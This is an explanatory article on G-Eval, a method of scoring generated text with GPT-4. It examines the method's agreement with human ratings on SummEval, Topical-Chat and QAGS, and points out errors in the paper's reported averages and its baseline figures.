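# G-Eval: how well GPT-4's scores for generated text agreed with human ratings

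## Automatic scoring of text and how its agreement with people is measured

G-Eval is a method for scoring machine-written text with a large language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text. The model takes the text and written criteria as input and outputs a score. Liu, Iter and four colleagues, all at Microsoft, introduced the method in *G-Eval* in March 2023 and presented the paper that December in Singapore at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. In the paper's best-known result, the scores that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to news summaries had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, higher than that of any earlier automatic measure in the comparison.

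Generated text is hard to score mainly because most writing tasks have many good answers. Two people who summarize the same news story will pick different facts and words, and both summaries may be fine. Conversation is even harder to score, since almost any remark allows dozens of sensible replies. Quality also has several parts, so a summary can read smoothly and still get the facts wrong. Human raters can handle these difficulties, but they are slow and expensive. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) point out in *USR* that developers of dialogue systems typically save human evaluation for the final model and rely on an automatic measure until then.

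### Earlier measures

The oldest measures in common use are reference-based, meaning they compare the machine's text with a reference text written by a person. ROUGE, designed for summaries, counts how many of the reference's words and short word sequences appear in the summary. BLEU, designed for translation, counts how many of the machine's words and short word sequences appear in the reference, and lowers the score of very short outputs.

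Scores that count shared words can miss serious faults in a text. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, give the example of "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and the same sentence with "not" added, which share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings. Mehri and Eskenazi took the ten most common tokens in a set of conversations, mostly words like "the" and "to" plus some punctuation, and used that string as every reply. It beat a trained dialogue model by 3.6 points on a word-overlap score.

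In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) replaced exact matching with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each word in its context. Words with similar meanings get similar numbers. BERTScore pairs each word with its nearest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities. This helps with paraphrases, which BLEU can score too low. For example, given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Like BLEU, BERTScore needs a reference.

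Another family drops that requirement and uses probability. BARTScore, from Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, takes a language model called BART and adds up the log probabilities it assigns to the words $y_1, \dots, y_m$ of a text, given some other text $x$:

$$\text{BARTScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \omega_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The weights $\omega_t$ are equal in practice. If $x$ is the source article, the score measures how likely the model is to generate the summary from it. *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) makes the same calculation with GPT-3 and other models, but starts the prompt with an instruction that names the quality being scored, such as a request for a fluent and grammatical summary.

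Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, built UniEval by training a mid-sized model, T5, to answer yes-or-no questions like "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The researchers used reference summaries as good examples and damaged them to make bad ones. They swapped in a sentence from a different summary to make one incoherent, and repeated, deleted or shuffled a run of words to make one disfluent. This required no human ratings. The G-Eval paper describes the group of measures that includes UniEval as learning from human ratings, which is a mistake in UniEval's case. Yang Liu and Chenguang Zhu worked on both UniEval and G-Eval, and the G-Eval paper takes its three benchmarks from the UniEval paper.

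### Three sets of human ratings

These are meta-evaluation benchmarks: sets of texts with human ratings, which researchers use to test automatic measures.

The 0.514 figure comes from testing G-Eval on *SummEval*. To build it, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) picked 100 articles at random from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories, and collected summaries of each from 16 systems, for a total of 1,600. Raters scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. Coherence is how well the sentences build into an organized whole, and fluency is the quality of individual sentences. Consistency is whether the article supports everything in the summary, and relevance is whether the summary selects the important content.

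Eight people rated each summary: five crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and three experts. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarization, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it. Some later papers misreport these numbers. For example, Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, give three crowd workers and two experts. The total of 12,800 ratings that Fabbri and colleagues report is only possible with eight raters per summary.

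The choice of group matters a great deal, because Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between the experts' average ratings and the crowd workers'. They trusted the experts more and tested automatic measures against the expert ratings only. Even the experts did not agree much at first. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.41, below the crowd workers' 0.49. In a second round, the experts could see each other's scores while they rechecked ratings that differed by more than two points, and alpha rose to 0.71. The 0.41 is therefore the better guide to how far three experts agree when they work alone.

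The summaries also predate GPT-3. They come from systems published between 2017 and 2019, and some have crude faults, such as a phrase repeated three times. On consistency, however, most of the systems averaged above 4.8 out of 5, which leaves few differences for any measure to detect on that dimension.

The second benchmark, Topical-Chat, covers dialogue. It is named after a collection of conversations in which people discuss given facts, and its ratings come from Mehri and Eskenazi. They sampled 60 conversations and gathered six possible next replies for each, 360 in total. One trained model wrote four of the six, under different sampling settings. The other two were the original human reply and a new one written by a person for the study. Six dialogue researchers rated the replies, three per reply, after a practice round and a meeting to settle the instructions. Liu and colleagues use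 four of the rated qualities, under names from Zhong and colleagues: naturalness, coherence and engagingness, each scored from 1 to 3, and groundedness (whether the reply uses the given fact), scored 0 or 1.

The average Spearman correlation between two raters was 0.49 for naturalness, 0.56 for coherence, 0.58 for engagingness and 0.71 for groundedness. An automatic measure could exceed these figures, because researchers compare it with the average of three people, which is less noisy than one person's ratings. For overall quality, the two kinds of human reply averaged 4.25 and 4.80 out of 5, while the machine replies all fell between 2.29 and 2.76. A measure that could only tell human writing from this one model's writing would therefore correlate fairly well with the ratings.

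QAGS, the third benchmark, covers only factual consistency. Wang and colleagues took 235 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles from one system and 239 summaries from another system trained on XSum, a set of news stories with one-sentence summaries. Three crowd workers judged whether the article supported each sentence of a summary. The summary's score is the share of its sentences that a majority judged to be supported. Since an XSum summary has one sentence, its score can only be 0 or 1. Agreement among the workers, measured by alpha, was 0.51 for the CNN/DailyMail part and 0.34 for the XSum part, so the XSum ratings are not very reliable.

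### Three correlation coefficients

All three coefficients range from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the two sets of scores agree perfectly in the sense that the coefficient measures, and 0 means they show no relation of that kind.

Pearson's $r$ measures how close the scores come to a straight-line relation. For human ratings $x_i$ and model scores $y_i$, with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

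Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks instead of scores, with tied items each given the average of the ranks they cover. Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of pairs of items that both sets of scores put in the same order ($C$) minus the number they put in opposite orders ($D$), divided by the total number of pairs.

Suppose a person and a model score five summaries of one article (the numbers are invented):

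| Summary | Human rating | Model score | Human rank | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |

The model gives D and E the same score, so each gets rank 3.5, the average of ranks 3 and 4. Pearson's $r$ is 0.55 and Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.56. Kendall's $\tau$ compares how the person and the model order each of the ten pairs. They order six pairs the same way, all of them pairing A or B with C, D or E. They order three pairs differently (A–B, C–D and C–E), and D–E is a tie, which counts as neither agreement nor disagreement. Kendall's $\tau$ is therefore (6 − 3)/10 = 0.30.

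A common variant, $\tau_b$, adjusts for ties by dividing by the square root of $P_x P_y$, where $P_x$ is the number of pairs without a tie in the human ratings and $P_y$ is the number without one in the model's scores. In this example, $\tau_b$ is 3/√(10 × 9), or 0.32. If the model had ranked D and E correctly, $\tau$ would be 0.40, and if it had reversed them, 0.20. Ordering them at random would therefore give 0.30 on average, slightly less than $\tau_b$ gives for the tie. The difference is tiny here but can be larger when there are more ties, and a model that replies only in whole numbers from 1 to 5 has to give many of SummEval's 16 summaries the same score.

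The example also shows roughly what a Spearman correlation near 0.5 looks like. The model ranks A and B above the others but in the wrong order, and it puts the middling summary last. There is no exact conversion from $\rho$ to a share of correctly ordered pairs, but if both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped and have no ties, 0.5 corresponds to about two pairs in three. An article in SummEval has 16 summaries, which make 120 pairs. A measure at that level would order about 80 of them as the human raters did, compared with 60 for random guessing. The mistakes fall mostly on pairs that the raters also scored closely, so such a measure is much better at telling a good summary from a bad one than at choosing between two decent ones.

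None of the coefficients measures whether the scores are too high or too low. Subtracting 1 from every model score in the table would leave them all unchanged, and a model could score every summary two points below the human raters and still correlate perfectly with them. Zhang and colleagues stretch BERTScore's narrow range of values to make it easier to read, which also leaves its correlation with human ratings unchanged.

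### One correlation per article, or one for everything

With 100 articles and 16 summaries of each, there are two obvious ways to get a single number. One is to pool all 1,600 summaries and compute one correlation. The other, summary-level correlation, is to compute a separate correlation among the 16 summaries of each article and average the 100 results. In the notation of Fu and colleagues, slightly simplified, with $g$ for the coefficient, $n$ articles and $J$ summaries of each,

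$$F = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big([y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,J}],\ [x_{i,1}, \dots, x_{i,J}]\big)$$

Liu and colleagues follow Zhong and colleagues in using this second method on SummEval, and the 0.514 is a number of this kind.

Either the pooled or the summary-level correlation can be higher than the other. If a measure gives low scores to all summaries of hard-to-summarize articles but orders the summaries within each article at random, its pooled correlation could be respectable, while its summary-level correlation would be about zero. A measure that ordered every article's summaries perfectly but scored some articles more harshly than others for no good reason would have a summary-level correlation of 1 and a lower pooled correlation. The summary-level correlation is the relevant one for choosing between summaries of the same article. However, it is undefined for an article whose 16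 summaries all have the same rating, because the formula divides by zero. This is a real possibility for SummEval's consistency ratings, which are close to the maximum.

For QAGS, each article has one summary, so the correlation has to be computed across articles. Wang and colleagues also call their figures "summary-level", but they mean only that each summary is one data point.

Researchers can also average each system's scores over all the texts and then correlate the averages. This usually gives much higher correlations, because the errors on individual texts cancel out. Mehri and Eskenazi report that on Topical-Chat, their measure, USR, had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.42 for individual replies and 1.0 for system averages.

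## How G-Eval produces a score

G-Eval rates a text on one dimension at a time, so rating one summary on all four of SummEval's dimensions takes four separate prompts.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a summary of a football article. In the article, Paul Merson restarts a row with Andros Townsend, a Tottenham midfielder, after Townsend came on with only seven minutes left of a 0–0 draw with Burnley. The summary begins by wrongly saying that Merson came on. G-Eval scores it 2.59 out of 5 for coherence.

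### The prompt

The coherence prompt has these parts, in this order:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task introduction | The model will get one summary of a news article and has to rate it on one metric |
| Evaluation criteria | Coherence, from 1 to 5, is "the collective quality of all sentences"; a summary should be well organized and not "a heap of related information" |
| Evaluation steps | 1. Read the article and identify its main topic and key points. 2. Compare the summary with the article, checking that it covers them in a clear and logical order. 3. Assign a score from 1 to 5 |
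| Text to rate | The article, then the summary |
| Form | "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY):" and, on the next line, "- Coherence:" |

Some of the prompt wording only makes sense for human readers. The task introduction includes a request to keep the document open while reviewing, and the consistency prompt, which Chiang and Lee reprint, includes the sentence "Annotators were also asked to penalize summaries that contained hallucinated facts." For coherence, consistency and relevance, though not for fluency, GPT-4 therefore works from much the same definitions as SummEval's raters did, which makes the comparison between them fairer.

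People wrote the introduction and the criteria, but a language model wrote the evaluation steps. Liu and colleagues gave the model the introduction and criteria followed by the line "Evaluation Steps:", and it continued with a numbered list, which they added to the prompt. They print one list, for coherence, and do not specify whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote it. One copy of that list in their May 2023 preprint mistakenly gives a scale of 1 to 10 with 5 as the highest score. The conference version has 1 to 5.

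Liu and colleagues call this technique "auto chain-of-thought", a name that can mislead. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning about the particular problem before it answers. This reasoning can change the answer because everything the model has written becomes input for the next word. For the Merson summary, the model would first write a few lines on how the sentences fit together and then choose a number. In G-Eval, the model writes nothing about the summary before scoring it. The steps are general instructions for rating coherence, and they stay the same for every article and summary. Liu and colleagues suggest that the steps can also help to explain the results, but the steps do so only in a weak sense, because they describe what the model is supposed to do and not why this summary got 2.59 instead of 4.

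It is also unclear how much the steps add to the criteria. Chiang and Lee observe that the steps often just paraphrase the criteria. The coherence steps do add a check that the summary covers the article's key points, but this is closer to SummEval's definition of relevance than to its definition of coherence. A model that followed the steps could mark down a well-organized summary for leaving something out. In Liu and colleagues' own test, adding the steps improved GPT-4's agreement with the human raters only slightly.

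### Filling in a form

The prompt ends with a blank entry, "- Coherence:", and the natural continuation is a score. Liu and colleagues call this form-filling and contrast it with GPTScore. In simplified notation, the two methods use different probabilities:

$$\text{GPTScore:}\quad p(\text{summary} \mid \text{instruction, article})$$

$$\text{G-Eval:}\quad p(\text{rating} \mid \text{instruction, article, summary})$$

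GPTScore scores a summary by the probability the model assigns to its words, so an accurate summary can lose points for an unusual name or turn of phrase. G-Eval gives the model the summary as input and has it predict just the rating, so an unusual word lowers the rating only if the model treats it as a fault under the criteria.

Form-filling also had a practical advantage in 2023 because it needs only the model's reply. GPTScore needs the model's probability for every token (a word or piece of one) in the summary, and OpenAI did not provide these probabilities for GPT-4.

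### From replies to a score

Liu and colleagues noticed two problems with using the model's reply directly as the score. On some tasks, the model gives nearly every text the same number, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, which leaves little variation to correlate with human ratings. The model also tends to answer in whole numbers even when the prompt explicitly requests decimals, so many texts tie. The human ratings are finer, since an average of three experts' scores can take 13 values between 1 and 5, compared with five for a whole-number reply.

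Their remedy is to use the probability of every possible score, and not only the score that the model happens to give. If the allowed scores are $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the model gives score $s_i$ the probability $p(s_i)$, then

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so Liu and colleagues estimated them. They had GPT-4 answer each prompt 20 times at temperature 1 and used the frequency of each answer as its probability. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are, and at 1 the model picks each token as often as its probabilities imply.

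Here is an invented example with two summaries:

| Answer | Times given to summary A | Times given to summary B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |

For summary A, the estimated probabilities of ratings 2, 3 and 4 are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the score is 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.8. For summary B, the score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2. The most frequent rating is 3 in both cases, so a method that used only that rating would give both summaries the same score. The weighted score is higher for B because the model gave it more 4s and fewer 2s than it gave A.

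With sampled answers, the score is the average of 20 ratings, so it moves in steps of 0.05 and has 81 possible values between 1 and 5. Ties become rarer but still happen. Suppose GPT-4 gives each of two summaries a 3 with probability 0.99, and otherwise gives the first a 4 and the second a 2. Their exact scores would be 3.01 and 2.99, but each has a chance of about 82% (0.99 to the 20th power) of getting twenty 3s, so the two will usually tie. Sampling is therefore worst at separating summaries when GPT-4 almost always gives the same rating, which is one of the problems the weighting was supposed to solve.

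Scores based on 20 answers are also somewhat noisy. If the probabilities in the example were GPT-4's true ones, a new set of 20 answers would typically change either score by about 0.13. A and B, whose scores are 0.4 apart, would almost always keep the same order. But with answers spread this widely, two summaries whose true scores differed by only 0.1 would be ranked in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

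The temperature is in some doubt, because Microsoft's guide for developers, *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts*, gives G-Eval's setting as 2, not 1. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes unlikely answers more common. In the example, counting only the answers 2, 3 and 4, A's expected score would rise from 2.8 to 2.86 and B's would fall from 3.2 to 3.14. B would still score higher, but the gap would shrink by almost a third and the noise would grow.

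The Merson summary's score of 2.59 cannot be the average of 20 whole-number answers, because it is not a multiple of 0.05. It could come from GPT-3.5, for which Liu and colleagues did not need to sample, or be the average of 17 usable answers that add up to 44. It could also be just an illustration.

Reading the probabilities directly avoids the sampling noise, but the formula gives a sensible average only if the probabilities of the allowed scores add up to 1. They don't, because a model always gives some probability to other tokens, such as a space or the start of a sentence. The usual fix is to divide by the sum of the allowed scores' probabilities. The result always looks plausible, even if the model was about to write something else entirely. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran G-Eval's four SummEval prompts on seven open models. In all 44,800 cases,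 the most probable next token was not an allowed score. The resulting scores had correlations with human ratings from about −0.06 to 0.63, so they were not always useless. But anyone who runs G-Eval this way should check what the model would have written.

### Irregularities in the prompts

Chiang and Lee found that the fluency prompt Liu and colleagues released for SummEval did not match the task given to human raters. The prompt uses a scale of 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 5, and its criteria are quite different. OpenAI's *How to evaluate a summarization task* (2023), a programming tutorial based on G-Eval, includes a fluency prompt with the same 1 to 3 scale. In that prompt, a summary gets a 1 if it has many errors that make it hard to understand, a 2 if it has some errors, and a 3 if it has few or none.

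The criteria are a more serious problem than the shorter scale, which does not by itself lower a correlation because none of the three coefficients depends on the units. Under this wording, every summary with few or no errors deserves a 3, however clumsy its sentences, while a human rater could still give some of them a 4 and others a 5. When Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT write an analysis before its rating, the mismatched scale and criteria significantly lowered its correlation with the human ratings. They think this happened because a model that analyzes a text first follows the criteria more closely. They wrote a new fluency prompt for their own experiments. They also found that the fluency results Liu and colleagues released came from a prompt without evaluation steps, although the prompts for the other three dimensions included them.

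The fluency scores may be especially fragile for this reason. *AllSummedUp* (Herserant and Guigue, 2025) reran several measures on SummEval, reusing published code where possible. G-Eval's correlation with the human fluency ratings was −0.01 with the open model Gemma 3 and −0.07 with Qwen 2.5, compared with 0.38 to 0.62 on the other dimensions. The paper does not trace the low fluency correlations to the prompt, and the change of model could also be responsible.

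Fluency's 1-to-3 scale can also confuse people reading the scores. OpenAI's tutorial describes all four dimensions as running from 1 to 5, and one summary in its results gets a 5 for coherence and a 3 for fluency. The 3 looks mediocre, but it is the highest possible fluency score. The tutorial also takes a single answer at temperature 0 and leaves out the weighting, so its scores are whole numbers.

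The paper includes only one Topical-Chat prompt, for engagingness, and that prompt contradicts itself. Its third evaluation step is to explain the rating briefly, citing specific aspects of the reply, but the form at the end is marked "scores ONLY". If the model did add an explanation, it would come after the score and so could not inform it, although the instruction to explain might still influence the score. Chiang and Lee dropped this step from their version. They had to assemble their Topical-Chat prompts from the instructions Mehri and Eskenazi gave to human raters, so they could not be sure that their prompts matched the original ones.

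The prompt for QAGS departs furthest from the method. It has no evaluation steps, numerical scale or form. It contains a one-line definition of factual consistency, the article, the summary and the question "Does the summary contain factual inconsistency?" The natural reply is yes or no, and Liu and colleagues do not explain how they turned it into a score. One obvious way is to count "no" as 1 and "yes" as 0, so that the score is the probability of "no", estimated as the share of "no" answers in 20 samples. They present the prompt as an example, so the version they ran may have contained more. If it did not, their QAGS results come from asking GPT-4 a plain question, without the evaluation steps or form that G-Eval uses elsewhere in the paper. SummEval's consistency prompt has both, covers the same quality and would have been easy to reuse.

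## Agreement with human ratings on three benchmarks

G-Eval-4 has the highest average Spearman correlation with human ratings in all three of Liu and colleagues' result tables, but the size of its lead varies a lot. On news summaries, its lead over the best earlier measure is clear for one dimension and close to zero for another. On dialogue, most of the lead probably comes from a labeling mistake.

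### SummEval

These are summary-level values of Spearman's ρ from the conference version of the paper. ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, has the highest average of the three ROUGE variants compared.

| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 |
| G-Eval-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
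| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| GPTScore | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.403 | 0.381 | 0.417 |
| BARTScore | 0.448 | 0.382 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.385 |
| BERTScore | 0.284 | 0.110 | 0.193 | 0.312 | 0.225 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.184 | 0.187 | 0.159 | 0.290 | 0.205 |

G-Eval-4 is far ahead of the measures that only compare a summary with a reference. Its average is more than twice BERTScore's.

UniEval comes much closer to G-Eval-4, although Zhong and colleagues needed only five hours and two graphics cards to train it. The two are nearly equal on coherence, where G-Eval-4 scores 0.582 and UniEval 0.575. G-Eval-4's largest lead is on relevance, at 0.547 against 0.426. This lead is more impressive because UniEval uses a reference summary to score relevance and GPT-4 does not. However, Zhong and colleagues also trained a separate version of UniEval for each dimension, and two of the four do better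 than the main version. The relevance version reaches 0.463 and the consistency version 0.472, which would reduce G-Eval-4's leads to 0.084 and 0.035.

With GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, G-Eval is behind UniEval on all four dimensions and no better on average than GPTScore, whose figures come from the same model, text-davinci-003. G-Eval-3.5 is ahead of GPTScore by 0.006 on coherence, 0.021 on fluency and 0.004 on relevance, and behind by 0.063 on consistency. With the model held constant, form-filling gains almost nothing here, and most of G-Eval-4's lead over GPTScore seems to come from GPT-4. Liu and colleagues, however, take G-Eval's results against GPTScore as evidence that form-filling works.

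### The 0.514 average

The paper's best-known number is 0.514, printed as the average of four figures whose average is 0.536. The May 2023 preprint also prints 0.514, but its four figures average 0.523. The table below shows G-Eval-4's figures in both versions, along with Kendall's τ as Chiang and Lee recalculated it.

| G-Eval-4 on SummEval | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean of the four | Printed average |
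|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ, preprint | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.547 | 0.523 | 0.514 |
| ρ, conference version | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.536 | 0.514 |
| τ, preprint | 0.457 | 0.425 | 0.378 | 0.433 | 0.423 | 0.418 |
| τ, conference version | 0.457 | 0.425 | 0.455 | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.418 |
| τ, recalculated | 0.463 | 0.419 | 0.457 | 0.409 | 0.437 | none |

Only the fluency figures changed between the two versions, and the same is true in the rows for G-Eval-4 with parts of the method removed. In the preprint, the averages in those rows match the figures in their columns. In the conference version, the fluency figures in those rows are higher but the averages are the same, so Liu and colleagues appear to have replaced the fluency results and forgotten to update the averages.

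That explains the gap between 0.523 and 0.536, but not the 0.514. Given the other three correlations, the fluency correlation would have to be 0.420 for the average to be 0.514. The 0.514 may be left over from an even earlier draft, but this is a guess. Similarly, G-Eval-3.5's printed average is 0.401, but its columns average 0.409.

These errors make G-Eval look slightly worse than it should. G-Eval-4's average lead over UniEval is 0.040 as printed, but about 0.06 when calculated from the columns of the conference version. The change to the fluency column matters more, because it raised G-Eval-4's lead over UniEval on fluency from 0.006 in the preprint to 0.057 in the conference version. Liu and colleagues do not explain the new figures.

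Chiang and Lee tried to reproduce the published results in the easiest possible way. They took the GPT-4 responses that Liu and colleagues had released, ran the released code on them to compute the correlations, and got numbers that were "quite different" from the paper's. They cite the preprint, and the largest difference in τ from the preprint is indeed on fluency, at 0.457 against 0.378. The conference version's 0.455 almost removes it. Coherence and consistency are each within 0.006 of the published values, which leaves relevance, where the recalculated τ is lower by 0.024. None of this affects the ranking, since all four recalculated values are still above UniEval's. (Chiang and Lee's Pearson correlations cannot serve as a check on the published ρ, because they pool all 1,600 summaries instead of averaging over articles.)

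The released fluency responses came from a prompt without evaluation steps, so their recalculated τ of 0.457 should match the conference version's row for G-Eval-4 without the steps. Fluency is 0.431 in that row, but the recalculated value is much closer to the 0.455 in the row for the full method. Liu and colleagues may have put results from a run without the steps in the row for the full method, although a near match on one number is weak evidence.

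### Topical-Chat

For dialogue, these are the values of Spearman's ρ, with two rows for UniEval because the published sources disagree about it:

| Measure | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval-4 | 0.565 | 0.605 | 0.631 | 0.551 | 0.588 |
| G-Eval-3.5 | 0.539 | 0.544 | 0.691 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| UniEval, in its own paper | 0.514 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.575 | 0.577 |
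| UniEval, in the G-Eval paper | 0.330 | 0.455 | 0.430 | 0.453 | 0.417 |
| USR | 0.325 | 0.377 | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.403 |
| BERTScore | 0.209 | 0.233 | 0.335 | 0.317 | 0.273 |

Liu and colleagues write that G-Eval "substantially surpasses" all earlier measures on this benchmark. G-Eval-4 leads UniEval by 0.171 if we use their figure for UniEval, but by 0.011 if we use the one Zhong and colleagues report. Compared with Zhong and colleagues' figures, G-Eval-4 scores higher on naturalness and engagingness but lower on coherence and groundedness.

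The most likely explanation is that UniEval's numbers are in the wrong columns. Chiang and Lee noticed that the caption of the table in the G-Eval paper names Spearman and Kendall correlations, while the headings are for Pearson and Spearman. The headings seem to be right for most rows, since the numbers for the older measures are identical to the Pearson and Spearman values in the UniEval paper. UniEval's own pairs are 0.455 and 0.330 for naturalness, 0.602 and 0.455 for coherence, 0.573 and 0.430 for engagingness, and 0.577 and 0.453 for groundedness. The second number is 0.12 to 0.15 lower each time, but no other row has a drop of more than 0.04. Kendall's τ is normally well below Spearman's ρ on the same data, so UniEval's pairs look like ρ and τ, as in the caption.

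UniEval's ρ for engagingness may not be 0.430. Liu and colleagues describe UniEval as the best of the earlier measures on all dimensions, but 0.430 would put it behind USR, at 0.465.

This is still an inference, and I am less confident about the first number in each pair than the second, because the first numbers do not exactly match any published UniEval result. They average 0.552, between the 0.533 that Zhong and colleagues report for Pearson's r and the 0.577 they report for ρ. Perhaps Liu and colleagues ran UniEval again and got slightly different results. If the first numbers are ρ, G-Eval-4's lead in that run was 0.036.

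*SEEval* (Wu, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) repeats the row that gives UniEval's Spearman correlation as 0.417. This puts UniEval far below G-Eval run with Claude 3 Sonnet (0.556), whereas the 0.577 from UniEval's own paper would put it slightly above. *DecompEval* (Ke, Huang and colleagues, 2023) also gives 0.577, but copies it from the UniEval paper, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

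GPT-3.5 does as well as GPT-4 on this benchmark, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is relatively easy for G-Eval. But an average of 0.59 is far from perfect agreement. Noise in the human ratings may explain this result better, at least for naturalness, coherence and engagingness, where G-Eval-4 already agrees with the average rating more closely than two human raters agreed with each other. A better model might have little room left to score higher.

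The human raters agreed more on groundedness, at 0.71, but G-Eval-4 reached only 0.551. Ke and colleagues got 0.659 from a much smaller model, the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5-XL, by asking it a yes-or-no question about each sentence of the reply and then about the whole reply. Their method was well behind on the other three dimensions, and its average was 0.499.

### QAGS

On factual consistency, the two parts of the benchmark give quite different pictures:

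| Measure | CNN/DailyMail r | CNN/DailyMail ρ | XSum r | XSum ρ | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval-4 | 0.631 | 0.685 | 0.558 | 0.537 | 0.611 |
| UniEval | 0.682 | 0.662 | 0.461 | 0.488 | 0.575 |
| G-Eval-3.5 | 0.477 | 0.516 | 0.211 | 0.406 | 0.461 |
| BARTScore | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.184 | 0.159 | 0.420 |
| BERTScore | 0.576 | 0.505 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.256 |

G-Eval-4's lead comes mainly from XSum. On the CNN/DailyMail part, G-Eval-4's ρ is about the same as BARTScore's, and both BARTScore and UniEval have a higher Pearson's r. BARTScore's ρ falls to 0.159 on XSum. Summaries in the CNN/DailyMail style copy a lot from the article, so a summary to which BARTScore's model gives a low probability may well contain something the article does not support. XSum summaries mostly use new wording, so an improbable sentence can easily be true.

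The UniEval row comes from the version that Zhong and colleagues trained only for consistency, which is probably a stronger baseline than the general version. G-Eval-4 does best on the XSum part of QAGS, where the human ratings are least reliable.

Liu and colleagues may have scored XSum summaries by averaging GPT-4's answers to a yes-or-no question. Each summary's human score was 0 or 1. If G-Eval's scores were also only 0 or 1, Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ would be equal, because replacing two values with their ranks does not change the correlation. But r was 0.558 and ρ was 0.537, so G-Eval's scores must have had more than two values, as they would if each were an average of 20 answers.

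The choice of scoring model matters much more here than on Topical-Chat. G-Eval's average ρ is 0.150 higher with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and with GPT-3.5 it is well below UniEval's. Two of the paper's averages for G-Eval-4 are again slightly wrong. It gives 0.599 for r and 0.525 for τ, but the columns average 0.595 and 0.532. The average for ρ is correct.

### How much of this could be chance

Liu and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests, so readers have to judge which differences are large enough to take seriously.

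In SummEval, a Spearman correlation near 0.5 across the 16 summaries of one article has a standard error of about 0.22. Averaging over 100 articles reduces this to about 0.022, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 on either side for one dimension. This rough calculation assumes that the articles are independent, but the same 16 systems wrote the summaries for all of them. If a measure happens to be good at judging those particular systems, averaging over articles does not remove that advantage.

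In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) tested how much this matters. They used the bootstrap, which draws many new datasets at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the correlation on each. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Researchers can redraw the articles, the systems or both. To compare these options, Deutsch, Dror and Roth split the articles and systems into halves 1,000 times, computed an interval on one half and checked whether it contained the correlation from the other. For summary-level correlations with SummEval's relevance ratings, redrawing only the articles gave intervals that contained the other half's correlation 73% of the time, rather than the intended 95%. Redrawing both raised this to 93%. The true uncertainty in G-Eval's SummEval figures is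 therefore probably larger than 0.04.

The problem is worse for correlations between system averages, because SummEval has only 16 systems. Deutsch and colleagues found a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2's Kendall correlation at that level, and calculated that ROUGE-2 could be putting 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. Summary-level intervals were narrower but still wide.

The choice of references adds uncertainty to reference-based measures. SummEval has 11 reference summaries per article, and *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) shows that BERTScore's confidence intervals widen when the bootstrap also resamples the references. G-Eval avoids this uncertainty because it uses no references, but its scores have sampling noise from GPT-4's answers.

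One measure can be better than another even when both have wide intervals. Both measures score the same summaries against the same ratings, so some of the chance variation affects them equally and cancels out in the difference. Deutsch and colleagues recommend testing the difference with a permutation test, which puts the two measures' scores on a common scale, swaps them at random for about half of the summaries, and recomputes the difference in correlation. If random swapping rarely produces a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. In their tests, BERTScore was significantly better than other measures at the summary level even though nearly all of the intervals overlapped.

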